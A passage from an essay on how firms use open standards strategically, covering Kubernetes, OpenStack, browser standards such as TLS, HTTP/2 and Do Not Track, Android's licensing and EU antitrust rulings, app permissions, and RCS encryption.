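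Amazon was the last of the largest cloud companies to join the foundation, becoming a top-tier member with a board seat on 9 August 2017. It announced a managed Kubernetes service that November and opened it to all customers in June 2018. Governor (2017), in *Amazon Web Services joins the Cloud Native Computing Foundation*, calls the earlier members the "Anyone But Amazon Club" and writes that Amazon seemingly had nothing to lose by joining if Kubernetes brought it more work. All these vendors and the Linux Foundation are clients of his firm, RedMonk, so he had no obvious reason to favour one of them.

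The survey figure supports his point. A company that runs Kubernetes on Amazon's machines can leave more easily, but it pays Amazon until it does. McLuckie later told GeekWire that cloud providers make money from open-source software indirectly, because customers use more infrastructure. This is true of every cloud provider, including the largest.

### What Google gained

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 26 percent, Microsoft at 19 and Google at 16. Google has roughly tripled its 2014 share in a market that has grown about fortyfold. Amazon has lost only two points since 2014, all of them in the past year, since it still had 29 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Google's gains over the first eleven years came from firms other than Amazon, such as IBM, which fell from 7 percent to about 1.

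Kubernetes probably explains little of Google's increase. Microsoft nearly doubled its share over the same period without having invented Kubernetes, and Google's latest three points came during a boom in AI spending, when its cloud revenue doubled in a year. In a later CNCF survey cited by theCUBE Research, 39 percent of respondents used Amazon's managed Kubernetes, 23 percent used Microsoft's, and fewer used Google's. Red Hat had nearly half the revenue from container software. TheCUBE Research concludes that Kubernetes probably did not earn Google the money it wanted, but that without it Google might not have been a serious competitor in the cloud. The second claim may be right, but it can't be tested.

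### OpenStack, a similar plan that failed to move Amazon

Other firms had already tried to use open source against Amazon. NASA and the hosting company Rackspace began OpenStack in 2010 as free software for running a cloud, including virtual machines, storage and networks. Darrow (2015), in *All aboard! Google climbs on the OpenStack train*, reports that hundreds of vendors had embraced it and that IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Rackspace and Cisco all sold clouds based on it. Like Google, these firms trailed Amazon. Google joined in July 2015, a week before the CNCF launched, to make Kubernetes work well on OpenStack.

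The sponsors did not catch up. According to Gartner, Rackspace's revenue grew by 5 percent in 2016 while the market grew by 31 percent, and its share fell from 2.7 to 2.2 percent. Amazon's share rose by more than four points. Mirantis, which had once compared OpenStack to Android and Amazon to the iPhone, conceded that the comparison had not quite worked.

One likely reason is that OpenStack replaced Amazon's cloud, while Kubernetes ran on Amazon's machines. A customer had to leave Amazon, or at least run a second cloud, to benefit from OpenStack, so its sponsors had to match Amazon's data centres and prices. Customers could adopt Kubernetes without leaving Amazon, which made it much easier to spread but also let Amazon earn money from it.

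OpenStack's sponsors also had to compete in the layer they were standardizing. Darrow describes them adding "special sauce" to their versions, which worried customers who wanted to switch vendors. Kubernetes left vendors more room to differ above and below the shared layer. Its certification probably helped too, but it can't fully explain the difference, because OpenStack's foundation also tied its trademark to compatibility tests.

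### Security after adoption

Kubernetes 1.0 allowed every request by default. An operator could load a file of access rules, but had to restart the server to change them. Role-based access control appeared as an experiment in 2016. It lets an administrator, for example, allow the payments team to restart its own programs but not to read another team's passwords. It reached beta in version 1.6 in March 2017, when a common installation tool began to switch it on, and became stable in version 1.8 that September. By then Amazon had joined the foundation. Craig Box, the Google employee who co-hosted the Kubernetes Podcast, said that robust access control came long after 1.0, which he described as a minimum viable product.

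Audit logging followed a similar path. A structured log of requests to the Kubernetes server arrived as an experiment in version 1.7, in June 2017, and became stable in September 2018. The server still logs nothing unless the operator supplies a policy for what to record. A company that doesn't supply one may have no record of which account an intruder used. In one break-in that became public in February 2018, intruders got into Tesla's cloud account through a Kubernetes console that had no password and used the account to mine cryptocurrency.

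PodSecurityPolicy was less successful. This feature, which dates from 2016, could stop a pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) from taking control of the machine it ran on. It was confusing to use, and turning it on in a working cluster (the group of machines that one copy of Kubernetes manages) blocked new pods until someone had written rules for them, so the developers could not make it the default. They deprecated it in April 2021, while it was still in beta, and removed it in version 1.25, in August 2022.

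Its replacement, Pod Security Admission, became stable in the same release. It offers three ready-made levels (privileged, baseline and restricted), which an administrator applies by labeling one section of a cluster at a time. It is simpler and can issue warnings before it blocks anything. A section with no label gets the privileged level, which restricts nothing, so an administrator still has to remember to apply a stricter one.

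Many companies never configure these settings themselves, because they buy Kubernetes as a managed service. Eric Brewer, the Google executive in Wong's interview, expects providers to take over more of the security work, and Google's managed service already enforces some isolation settings. This may protect customers better than optional features do, but it also gives them a reason to depend on the provider and does little for those who run Kubernetes on their own machines.

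Certification leaves this gap open because the required tests do not check whether network policies are enforced. A network policy is a rule such as "only the checkout program may reach the payments database". Kubernetes accepts the rule, but separate network software chosen by the operator must enforce it, and some popular choices have not enforced such rules. A shop could therefore buy a certified product, write the rule, see Kubernetes accept it, and still have a database that every program can reach.

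A product that let every user do everything could probably be certified too, though this is less certain. The tests run with an administrator's rights and mostly check that permitted operations work, which they would on a cluster with no restrictions. Linux Foundation's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Launches Certified Kubernetes Program* promises that the complete interface functions as specified, and the conformance group's slides, CNCF (2019), list its goals as consistency, portability and predictability. These qualities help customers switch vendors, and a cluster with no restrictions can have all of them.

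### How the predictions fare

Kubernetes only partly fits the economic theory's prediction about a lagging sponsor. Google trailed in cloud hosting, the layer where customers could now switch more easily, but it also earned its money there rather than in a neighbouring market. Competition could have eliminated the gain, as it does in the simple model without a complement. It did not, perhaps because clouds still differ in their databases, prices and, lately, AI chips. Orchestration looks more like a complement that Google was willing to make free, since it had no established product to lose.

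Amazon, the market leader, joined late, as the theory predicts, three years after Kubernetes was released. But the theory also predicts that a leader joins because the standard is hurting it, and Amazon's share was still growing as Kubernetes spread. Its customers were running Kubernetes on Amazon's machines, and Amazon seems to have joined to keep their business before losing much of it.

The prediction about control points fits Kubernetes worst. Google gave the name to a neutral body at version 1.0, before anyone could be sure that Kubernetes would win, and accepted a minority of the steering seats. It kept the influence that comes from employing many of the experts, but any company willing to hire them could gain that influence too. However, Google held Istio, a related project that manages traffic between programs, outside the foundation until 2022, which annoyed IBM, a company that had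 helped to build it. Beda contrasts Kubernetes with Android and Chrome, two open-source projects in which he says Google is clearly "in the driver's seat". Plausibly, Google gave up control where it needed Red Hat and others to commit, and kept it where it could. If so, Google was still acting strategically, but the prediction should be that a sponsor keeps as much control as its partners will tolerate.

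Security followed adoption, as the theory predicts, but it is less clear whether the designers knowingly postponed it. Beda recalls that the team first thought of giving each customer project its own cluster, whose users would already trust each other. Red Hat, whose service had many teams sharing machines, pushed for divisions within a cluster. By that account, access control came late partly because the founders had not anticipated the customers who would need it. Yet McLuckie told GeekWire in 2019 that companies like Google already had "great systems" for proving which program is making a request, while ordinary businesses still lacked them. The team knew about that problem from its own employer and released Kubernetes without a comparable solution. In the same conversation, Beda said that the industry treats security as somebody else's problem and adds it afterwards.

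## Browsers: how the makers took over the web standard

In 2004 more than nine in ten web users browsed with Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft had released its latest major version in 2001 and had little reason to hurry with another. Many developers tested their pages only in Internet Explorer, so people who used other browsers often ran into sites that didn't work. Most of those people used Opera, from a small Norwegian company; Mozilla, from the non-profit that had inherited Netscape's code; or Apple's year-old Safari.

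The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which had hundreds of member organizations, published the standard for HTML, the language of web pages. By then it was working to replace HTML with a stricter successor, XHTML. When a tag is missing from an HTML page, the browser guesses what the author meant, but an XHTML page with the same mistake fails to load. The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide* reports that most browsers were adding XHTML by 2004, but Internet Explorer was not. Authors who wrote XHTML had to send it to most visitors as ordinary HTML, so those visitors' browsers did not apply the strict error handling that XHTML was meant to introduce.

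### Three small browsers go around the W3C

At a W3C workshop in San Jose in June 2004, Opera and Mozilla proposed extending HTML step by step to support applications as well as documents. In their paper, quoted in SitePoint's *What's Going On*, they warned of "a rising threat of single-vendor solutions". The participants voted 14 to 8 against the proposal. W3C's archived wiki page *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* collects the losing side's reactions. Ian Hickson of Opera wrote that every browser maker present favoured some version of the idea, but that the other members easily outnumbered them. He also wrote that the only sustained applause of the day came when someone suggested dropping HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the plan.

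WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (4 June 2004) introduced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group, founded by people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera. The group planned to write specifications for mass-market browsers, "in particular Safari, Mozilla, and Opera", and submit the results to a standards body later.

Two of the group's design rules suited small browsers especially well. New features had to work alongside existing pages, and Brendan Eich of Mozilla wanted extra scripts that would make the features work in Internet Explorer too. Such scripts are adapters of the kind Katz and Shapiro describe. The specifications also had to define what a browser does with a faulty page, which helped small browsers such as Opera because users blamed Opera when it and Internet Explorer guessed differently about a missing tag.

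### The W3C gives up the text

According to *HTML Standards Process Returning from the Grave*, a post by the team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, the people working on the major browsers had largely abandoned the W3C's HTML group. The W3C announced in October 2006 that it would work with the WHATWG, and it closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009. *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (Pulse 2.0, 2019) reports that the two bodies divided the editing again in 2012, and each then kept its own version of HTML.

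The W3C's version mattered less and less. In April 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla opposed the W3C's plan to approve a new version of the DOM, the interface through which scripts change a page. The W3C had hundreds of other members, but *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* reports that the new version did not go forward and browsers did not implement it.

The W3C and the WHATWG settled their dispute in May 2019. Under the agreement, according to Neowin's *W3C and WHATWG agree on single HTML and DOM specs*, the WHATWG maintains the HTML and DOM standards. The W3C stops publishing its own versions, helps with tests and disputes, and may endorse snapshots of the WHATWG's text. The four companies that had opposed the W3C in 2018 steer the WHATWG under a governance structure and patent policy that they helped develop in 2017, according to the WHATWG's *FAQ*.

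By then the leading browser was Google's Chrome, which was released in 2008 and overtook Internet Explorer around 2012. The WHATWG's detailed specification helped a newcomer handle pages that developers had written for other browsers, though Google also advertised Chrome on its search page and started from Apple's open-source engine. Opera and later Microsoft rebuilt their browsers on Chrome's open-source code.

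These events mostly support the view that whoever ships the main implementations governs a standard, whatever body publishes it. The W3C had the recognition, the members and the formal procedure, but it lost to four companies that could decline to implement its text. The events of 2004 fit less well, because Microsoft shipped the main implementation while three laggards wrote the standard. Microsoft could keep developers from relying on a new feature for years, but it was doing little with its browser, and it lost some of that power as users left. A large market share therefore gives a firm power over a standard only while the firm keeps releasing new versions of its product.

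### SSL, PCT and TLS

In the mid-1990s, Microsoft trailed Netscape, which made the leading browser and designed SSL, a protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check the site's identity. Online shops needed it because few people would enter a card number that strangers could read. According to an account on dotat.at, the first version was so flawed that Netscape never released it. The second shipped with Netscape's browser but still had weaknesses. Microsoft revised it into a rival protocol called PCT, which only Microsoft's own browser and web server supported.

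Accounts of Microsoft's motive differ. In a 1996 message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, the security specialist Phillip Hallam-Baker wrote that Microsoft wanted to force Netscape to make SSL an open standard, because Netscape could otherwise change it at will and shut Microsoft out. O'Reilly's *The SSL/TLS Protocol* records a complaint from the rest of the industry that Microsoft wasn't interested in working with standards bodies. Both could be true. A second, incompatible protocol inconvenienced every bank that wanted to serve both browsers, and that gave Netscape a reason to negotiate. *Internet TAO*, an economics paper on this case, calls control over a protocol's versions a highly valued competitive asset, and Netscape stood to lose that control under a shared standard.

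Netscape's third version of SSL incorporated PCT's improvements, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, took over the work. A draft by Tim Dierks and Christopher Allen appeared in March 1997, and the finished standard, Transport Layer Security (TLS), in January 1999. TLS changed little apart from the method for detecting altered messages and the list of ciphers. Micro Focus' *SSL and TLS Terminology* describes it as effectively SSL 3.1 under a vendor-neutral name. Microsoft's own protocol disappeared, but Microsoft gained a standard that Netscape could no longer change alone.

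### "Must implement" and "must use"

TLS let any site encrypt but did not require it to. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) sets out the IETF's doctrine for such cases, which distinguishes features that products must implement from features that people must use. If security is "must implement", every product contains it, but its operator may switch it off. Schiller thought this reasonable because some networks are closed and protected, and encryption can slow them down. If every product includes encryption, operators who need it later will have it. He also warned that protocols meant for protected networks tend to end up on the open internet, and that by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add security.

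The doctrine works well when the operator who switches security off also suffers the harm. On the web, the site decided whether to encrypt, but its visitors bore much of the risk. Visitors could only check whether the address began with "http" or "https" and decide whether to carry on. For years many sites chose not to encrypt. Roberto Peon, a Google engineer, told the IETF in 2013 that the main reason was that encrypted pages loaded significantly more slowly.

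### Encryption in HTTP/2

Peon and his colleague Mike Belshe addressed the slowness by designing SPDY, a faster replacement for HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages. SPDY worked only over TLS, partly because, as http2 explained notes, equipment along the route assumed that unencrypted web traffic was old-style HTTP and sometimes broke anything else. Belshe also wanted sites to adopt encryption to get the extra speed. When the IETF adopted SPDY as the starting point for HTTP/2, it left open whether to require encryption, because some members felt their uses didn't need it.

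Then in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much web traffic the American government was collecting. The HTTP Working Group met in Vancouver that November, and its *HTTPbis Working Group Minutes* record that Chrome's and Firefox's engineers were not interested in unencrypted HTTP/2, but Microsoft's were. The IETF gauges opinion by asking people to hum. Those who couldn't live with doing nothing hummed strongly, and those who couldn't live with mandatory encryption for web browsing hummed more weakly. Even so, Roy Fielding, one of HTTP's original designers, argued that the group could not require encryption everywhere because people run HTTP servers in so many places.

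Daniel Stenberg, a programmer who followed the debate closely, puts the wish to inspect traffic first among the opponents' reasons in *TLS in HTTP/2* (daniel.haxx.se, 2015). Schools, prisons and anti-virus companies wanted to read what passed through their networks. Hallam-Baker had made a similar argument in 1996, that a company might need to read its staff's encrypted messages. Others worried about printers and fridges with too little computing power for encryption, or about the cost of the certificates that prove a site's identity.

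Mark Nottingham, who chaired the group, found a way around the disagreement. Nothing obliged a browser to support HTTP/2 without encryption, so Nottingham (2013) concluded that browsers could limit it to encrypted sites and the standard's text would not have to change. *Strengthening HTTP* (Nottingham, 2014) defends leaving an encryption requirement out of the standard. He argued that the IETF's method of rough consensus gave no guidance on a decision he considered political, and that people forced to use encryption against their wishes would stay with the old version or develop competing protocols. He preferred the pressure to come from browser makers acting independently.

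The final text doesn't meet even Schiller's weaker test, since a product can support HTTP/2 without supporting encryption. The strict rules, such as a minimum version of TLS, apply only to those who choose to encrypt. In practice, though, a site had to encrypt to serve browsers over the faster protocol. When Stenberg wrote in March 2015, no public browser supported unencrypted HTTP/2, and even Microsoft's test version lacked it. Companies still run HTTP/2 unencrypted between their own servers, where browsers aren't involved.

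### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was technically much simpler. With the setting on, a browser added one short line to every request to signal that the user preferred not to be tracked across sites. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer privacy in the United States, soon backed it. All the major browsers had it by 2012, according to the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020).

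The W3C began work on a common standard in 2011 and split it into two texts, one defining the signal and the other what a recipient should do about it. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of the signal text, set detailed requirements for browsers. For instance, a browser had to offer the setting and leave it off until the user chose otherwise. The text required recipients only to report their compliance in a standard format, though a site could also list outside audits of its tracking. The companion text on conduct never became a standard, and the W3C closed the working group in January 2019 because adoption had not progressed.

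Microsoft made matters worse in May 2012 by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default, which let advertisers argue that it no longer reflected anyone's decision. Fielding, who edited the standard, changed Apache, a widely used web server program, to discard the signal when it came from that browser. LWN, a technology news site, suggests that the default confused the issue. It probably did, but it can't be the main reason the signal failed, because recipients didn't start honouring it after Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015. Reddit, Twitter, Medium and Pinterest had honoured the signal at some point, but two of them later stopped.

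The advertising industry's main alliance had left the working group in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog, a privacy campaign group, left too, because its privacy director "just didn't think we were getting anywhere", as he told Consumer Watchdog. Firefox removed the setting in version 135 because most sites ignored it, according to heise online's *Is too rarely respected*. Chrome still offered it in July 2026.

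### Who paid, and who could refuse

A hypothetical news site earns $10,000 a month from advertising, $4,000 of it because advertisers can track readers. Encrypting the site costs $50 a month and brings in extra readers worth $100, because its pages load faster in Chrome and Firefox. The owner will encrypt even if they don't care about surveillance. If a quarter of the readers send Do Not Track, honouring it costs $1,000 a month and brings in nothing, because readers can't tell which sites comply.

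In both working groups, firms that stood to lose helped to keep the burdensome requirement out of the text. This made little difference for HTTP/2, because two browser makers could impose encryption by refusing HTTP/2 connections without it, and the expense fell on websites and network operators rather than the browser makers. With Do Not Track, browser makers controlled only the browser that sent the signal, which can't see what an advertising company does with a reader's history in its own database.

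Safari and Firefox block many trackers. Google announced in 2020 that Chrome would phase out the cookies that most trackers relied on, but later gave up the plan. Google, which makes the leading browser, earns most of its money from advertising, so it would have borne part of the cost of the change. When a few implementers can enforce a protection, users get it only if those implementers choose to.

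Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, is also a one-bit signal from the browser. A group of researchers, browser makers and campaigners proposed it in 2020 to tell sites not to sell or share the user's data. Unlike Do Not Track, it was proposed after California had given residents a legal right to refuse. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) counts at least a dozen states that require businesses to honour such signals, and lists settlements with companies that didn't, including the cosmetics chain Sephora in 2022. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer such a signal. Apple has added Global Privacy Control to a test version of Safari, though Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found the checkbox buried in the advanced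 settings.

The law hasn't solved the problem of verifying compliance. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the signal in 86 percent of cases, although Google's documentation describes how it limits advertising when it receives the signal. But because regulators, unlike browsers, can demand a company's records, the new signal has a better chance of being honored than the old one had.

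### The predictions on the web

Apple and Google fit the prediction that a sponsor trails in the layer it opens and earns its money in a neighbouring one. Apple sold computers, and Google sold search advertising before it had a browser. Opera fits only half of the prediction, because it trailed but made its money from browsers. Mozilla was a non-profit, and its motive may simply have been a web that worked for everyone. Netscape, contrary to the prediction, led when it published SSL, but it kept control of the protocol until a laggard pushed it into a shared standard, which is closer to what the theory expects.

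Microsoft, the browser market leader, did join late. It helped set up the WHATWG's governance thirteen years after the group began, when it had already lost its lead. The delay was somewhat shorter than this suggests, since the engineer in charge of Internet Explorer's platform was already discussing the W3C's revived HTML work in 2006.

The sponsors also kept control, more openly than Google did with Kubernetes. The WHATWG's text is open, but four browser makers hold the steering seats. Google has stayed and agreed to common governance since it took the lead, although a purely strategic sponsor should lose interest in a shared standard as its market share grows. It may value a working web because more web use means more searches. Or it may have little to fear from a shared text because the features its own browser supports largely determine what developers can use.

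The web's history fits the prediction that security follows adoption fairly well. The early web spread without encryption. SSL arrived within a few years because online shops wanted it, and browsers began requiring encryption for new features only after the web had become indispensable. SPDY is harder to reconcile with Anderson's account, because it required encryption from its first version and spread anyway. But it had advantages that most new standards lack. Sites that ignored it lost no visitors, since browsers fell back on ordinary HTTP, and Google owned both a popular browser and some of the busiest websites, so it could run the protocol at both ends before any other company adopted it.

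## Mobile: Android's open code and Google's contracts

In 2005 Google bought the small company that had started Android, an operating system for phones. Google made no phones and had no share of the phone software market. It earned almost all its money from advertising beside search results, and most people still searched on desktop computers. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which announced a fine against Google, describes Android as part of a strategy to keep people using Google Search after they moved to phones. A rival that supplied the phones' software could also have chosen their search engine.

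Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007. That November Google announced the Open Handset Alliance, a group of 34 companies including Samsung, Motorola, HTC and T-Mobile, and offered them Android for free. It published the code in October 2008, when the first Android phone went on sale. Anyone could copy the code, change it and sell phones that ran it. Phone makers saved the cost of writing or licensing an operating system, and Google got phones with its search box on the screen.

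Nokia, which sold more smartphones than any other company, stayed out. Its smartphones ran Symbian, which had just over half of the market in 2008, according to Gartner. That June Nokia offered €264 million for the shares in Symbian it did not already own, and promised to give the code to a non-profit foundation. Samsung, Sony Ericsson and Motorola joined, and the foundation published the complete code in February 2010. By the end of that year Samsung and Sony Ericsson had dropped Symbian, and Nokia had taken back its development. In February 2011 Nokia chose Microsoft's Windows Phone for its future smartphones.

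Formally, Nokia gave up more control than Google did, since its rivals had a say in the Symbian Foundation. But Nokia and Samsung both made their money from phones, so any improvement Samsung made to Symbian also helped Nokia, its largest competitor. OpenStack's sponsors had the same problem. Symbian was also old and hard for developers to work with, so it might have failed whoever controlled the code. The case is therefore only weak evidence that a leader can't rescue its platform by opening it.

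### How Google kept control

Android's licence permits forks, separate versions built from the same code, such as Amazon's Fire OS. Google's control comes from things the licence doesn't cover.

Google writes the Compatibility Definition Document, a list of what an Android device must be able to do, and a set of tests to go with it. A device has to pass before its maker can call it Android or install Google's apps. These requirements help apps written for one phone run on another, but they also give Google some discretion. In 2010 Dan Morrill, a manager on the Android team, wrote in an e-mail that phone makers could see Google was "using compatibility as a club". The e-mail came out in a lawsuit by Skyhook, which said Google had used a compatibility objection to push Skyhook's location software off Motorola's phones. Massachusetts courts rejected that complaint.

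The most valuable thing Google withholds is its app store, the Play Store, which users expect to find on a phone and cannot lawfully download themselves. From 2011, phone makers that wanted the store also had to install Google Search, and from August 2012 they had to install Google's Chrome browser too. Makers could always use Android's open code for free, but many apps depend on Google's proprietary programming interfaces and work badly without them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) notes that Google did not dispute that the gap between these interfaces and the open code kept growing.

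To get any of this, a maker first had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising not to sell any device that ran an incompatible fork, even one without Google apps. Suppose a maker sells 20 million phones a year with Google's apps at a profit of $10 each, and could also sell 500,000 Fire OS phones at a profit of $20 each. Selling the Fire OS phones would earn it $10 million but put $200 million at risk. Six of the largest makers refused to build Fire OS devices, telling Amazon they feared clearly breaching their agreements. Google argued that Fire OS failed for other reasons, such as the lack of the Play Store. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard the case, found that those reasons were not independent of Google's policy.

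Google also shared advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile operators that agreed not to install a competing search service on a specified range of devices. The Commission thought no rival could match this, because a rival search engine installed on only some of a maker's phones would have had to compensate the maker for losing Google's payments on all of them.

The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018. In 2022 the General Court upheld most of the decision but found that the Commission had not proved its case on revenue sharing, partly because of errors in its test of whether an equally efficient rival could compete. The court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google lost its final appeal on 2 July 2026, according to the press release *Google Android* (2026) from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

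The Commission's best evidence that preinstallation matters comes from 2016. On Android devices, which came with Google Search and Chrome, more than 95 percent of searches went through Google. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, less than 25 percent did. Any stronger preference for Microsoft's products among Windows phone buyers could hardly explain the whole gap.

The ruling leaves Google a good deal of control. The Commission objected to compatibility tests only where Google extended them beyond phones that carry its apps to all the other devices the same makers sold. Google answered that incompatible versions could threaten Android's survival and harm its reputation. The General Court found that Google had not shown why it couldn't forbid the use of the names "Google" and "Android" on incompatible phones, which would have restricted competition less. The Linux Foundation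 protects the Kubernetes name in much the same way.

### Permissions on Android

Android had permission scoping from its first version. An app had to declare which protected functions it wanted, such as the camera, contacts or text messages, and the system blocked the rest. Users saw the list before installing and could only accept all of it or cancel, so they could not install a torch app that requested their location without granting it. This design made little extra work for developers, because a running app could count on having everything it had asked for.

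For *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin, Hanna and colleagues (2011) built a tool that compared the permissions each app requested with the functions its code used. About a third of the 940 apps they checked requested permissions they did not need.

Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, then tested whether the list worked as a warning. They surveyed 308 Android users online and, in a laboratory, interviewed another 25 and watched them install apps. In both studies, 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions. In the laboratory, 42 percent did not know that the permissions existed. Asked what three permissions allowed an app to do, only 3 percent of survey respondents got all three right. The laboratory group was small and the survey relied on people's memories, but the two methods gave the same figure for attention despite their different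 weaknesses.

The list also treated trivial and serious requests much the same. For *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One* (2012), Felt, Egelman and Wagner asked 3,115 smartphone users how upset they would be if an app did each of 99 things. Running up charges on the phone bill ranked near the top and making the phone vibrate near the bottom, yet Android listed a permission for each.

Android 6, released in October 2015, asks for the riskier permissions one at a time, when the app first needs them. A user can refuse one and keep the app, or withdraw it later. Each approval lasts until the user changes it, although the system is often described as consent for each use. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar, Hosseini and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 36 people's phones in which about three-quarters of apps' requests for protected data came when the app was not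 visible. Participants said they would have blocked over a third of all requests. A person who lets a map app use their location while driving hasn't necessarily agreed to let it check at three in the morning. Android 10 added the option to allow location only while the app is in use, and Android 11 added permission for a single occasion in 2020. But when prompts are more frequent, people learn to tap "allow" without reading. Consent prompts for AI agents also have to give users enough control without asking so often that they stop reading.

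Android 6 also required developers to handle users' refusals to grant permissions. Google let apps written for older versions keep the old all-or-nothing screen, so developers could avoid the new prompts by sticking with an older version. That lasted until 2018, when the Play Store, which few developers could by then do without, began to require that new apps and updates be written for a recent version of Android.

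### Slow patches

When Google fixes a flaw in Android, chip makers and phone makers have to adapt the fix to their own versions of the code, and mobile operators may test it before it reaches users. A phone maker has already sold the phone and gains little from this work.

*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) used data from 20,400 devices and found that, on average, 87.7 percent of Android devices were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical flaws. Google's own Nexus phones did considerably better than average, which suggests that much of the delay in fixing flaws arose after Google had finished its work.

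Google began publishing monthly Android security patches in 2015, but the open licence lets phone makers use the code without ever issuing a patch, so a duty to do so had to come from a contract. In 2018 The Verge reported that Google's contracts now required makers of popular phones to deliver at least four security updates in the first year. From Android 10, Google also began to update some parts of the system directly through the Play Store. Both changes protect users and make phone makers more dependent on Google.

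### RCS and iMessage

Google trailed in messaging, too. Apple's iMessage, launched in 2011, uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. Texts between iPhones and Android phones went by SMS, which mobile operators can read and which handles pictures badly. This gave people a reason to buy the same kind of phone as their friends, especially in the United States, where many people use the messaging app that comes with the phone.

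After several of its own messaging apps did poorly, Google backed Rich Communication Services (RCS), a replacement for SMS that mobile operators had been developing since 2007. In 2015 Google bought Jibe, a company that runs RCS systems for operators. The GSMA, the operators' trade association, published a common version called the Universal Profile in November 2016.

That version had no end-to-end encryption, although iMessage had offered it for five years and WhatsApp had finished adding it that April. Google later added it to its own app, Google Messages, but only for chats in which everyone used that app. Thurrott's *GSMA Announces E2EE for RCS with Apple's Support* explains that this feature was not part of the standard. When Apple adopted RCS in September 2024, picture quality improved in chats between iPhones and Android phones, but those chats still lacked end-to-end encryption.

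Encryption entered the shared specification in March 2025 with version 3.0 of the Universal Profile, more than eight years after the first version. GSMA (2025) calls encryption the major step forward in version 3.0. The encryption uses Messaging Layer Security, an open protocol from the IETF. In *RCS Encryption*, written for the GSMA, Van Pelt (2025) says that RCS will be the first large messaging service in which apps from different providers can exchange encrypted messages.

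Encryption between iPhones and Android phones took another fourteen months to launch. In January 2026 Privacy Guides' *Encrypted RCS Spotted in iOS 26.3 Beta* (2026) reported that a test version of the iPhone's software had a setting for operators to switch encryption on, and that none had done so. Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) announced the launch on 11 May. Encryption is on by default, but the operators at both ends have to support it. The three largest American operators supported it from the first day, according to Engadget's *iOS end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling today in beta*. ケータイ Watch (2026) reported in September that three Japanese operators supported encrypted chats between the two kinds of phone. In Australia, Telstra launched RCS this year, but customers of the other two networks are still waiting for it,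 according to Information Age's *Optus, Vodafone users miss out as Telstra launches RCS* (2026). Daring Fireball's *iOS 26.5 Includes Beta Support for End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messaging* (2026) doubts that all RCS messages will ever be encrypted.

GSMA's *RCS Universal Profile Service Definition Document* (2026), version 4.0, currently requires RCS apps to enable encryption by default unless local regulations expressly prohibit it. An app's provider must make the same choice for everyone in a country, so it can't quietly exclude some users. Operators, however, may choose whether to offer any service the document describes. Because operators can't scan encrypted messages for fraud, the document directs apps to check for it on the phone instead.

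RCS is nominally an open standard, but Android users have mostly needed Google's app to use it. GrapheneOS, an independent, privacy-focused version of Android, has built an experimental RCS app that exchanges encrypted messages with Google Messages and iPhones. Sharma (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS just built its own RCS messaging app* that the initial version will still depend on Google Play. The developers hope to remove that dependence where operators support it.

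### Apple's case against opening up

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products connect to theirs. In *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users*, a statement of 23 September 2025, Apple argued that this endangers privacy. Other companies had asked for the full content of users' notifications and a history of the Wi-Fi networks they had joined. A Wi-Fi history could reveal a visit to a hospital or a courthouse, and Apple said it doesn't see this data itself. It also said the Commission had rejected its proposed safeguards. Apple held back features in Europe, including live translation through its earphones.

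The Commission replied that nothing in the Act obliges a company to lower its privacy standards. The Act lets a platform take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of its system, if it justifies them. Companies that receive personal data must also obey European privacy law, and users can decline to share it. The EU's highest court took a similar position in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars. Google had refused to admit an app for charging electric vehicles, citing security among other reasons. Digital Watch's *Google loses European court battle over Android Auto access* summarizes the ruling as requiring dominant companies to allow interoperability unless valid security risks exist.

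Apple's objection about notifications is serious. Even if a message is encrypted all the way to the phone, the notification displays its text, and another company's smartwatch app could copy that text to its own servers. The Berkeley studies support Apple here, because they give little reason to think a consent prompt would stop this. But the danger is where the text goes afterwards. Requiring the watch maker to process notifications on the device, with outside audits, would address that more directly than keeping rival watches out. Apple's objection would be sound if Apple showed that no such rule could work.

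Apple's record on messaging is less convincing. ETCentric's *End-to-End Encryption Bridges Gap Between iOS and Android* says that Apple's encryption did not reach Android users because the RCS standard didn't support it. That explains the delay after Apple adopted RCS, but not the thirteen years before. Apple could have offered iMessage on Android, and e-mails from its lawsuit with Epic Games show that its managers discussed doing so in 2013. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, worried that this would make it easier for iPhone families to give their children Android phones. Meanwhile, iPhone owners' messages to Android phones went by SMS, the least private option available.

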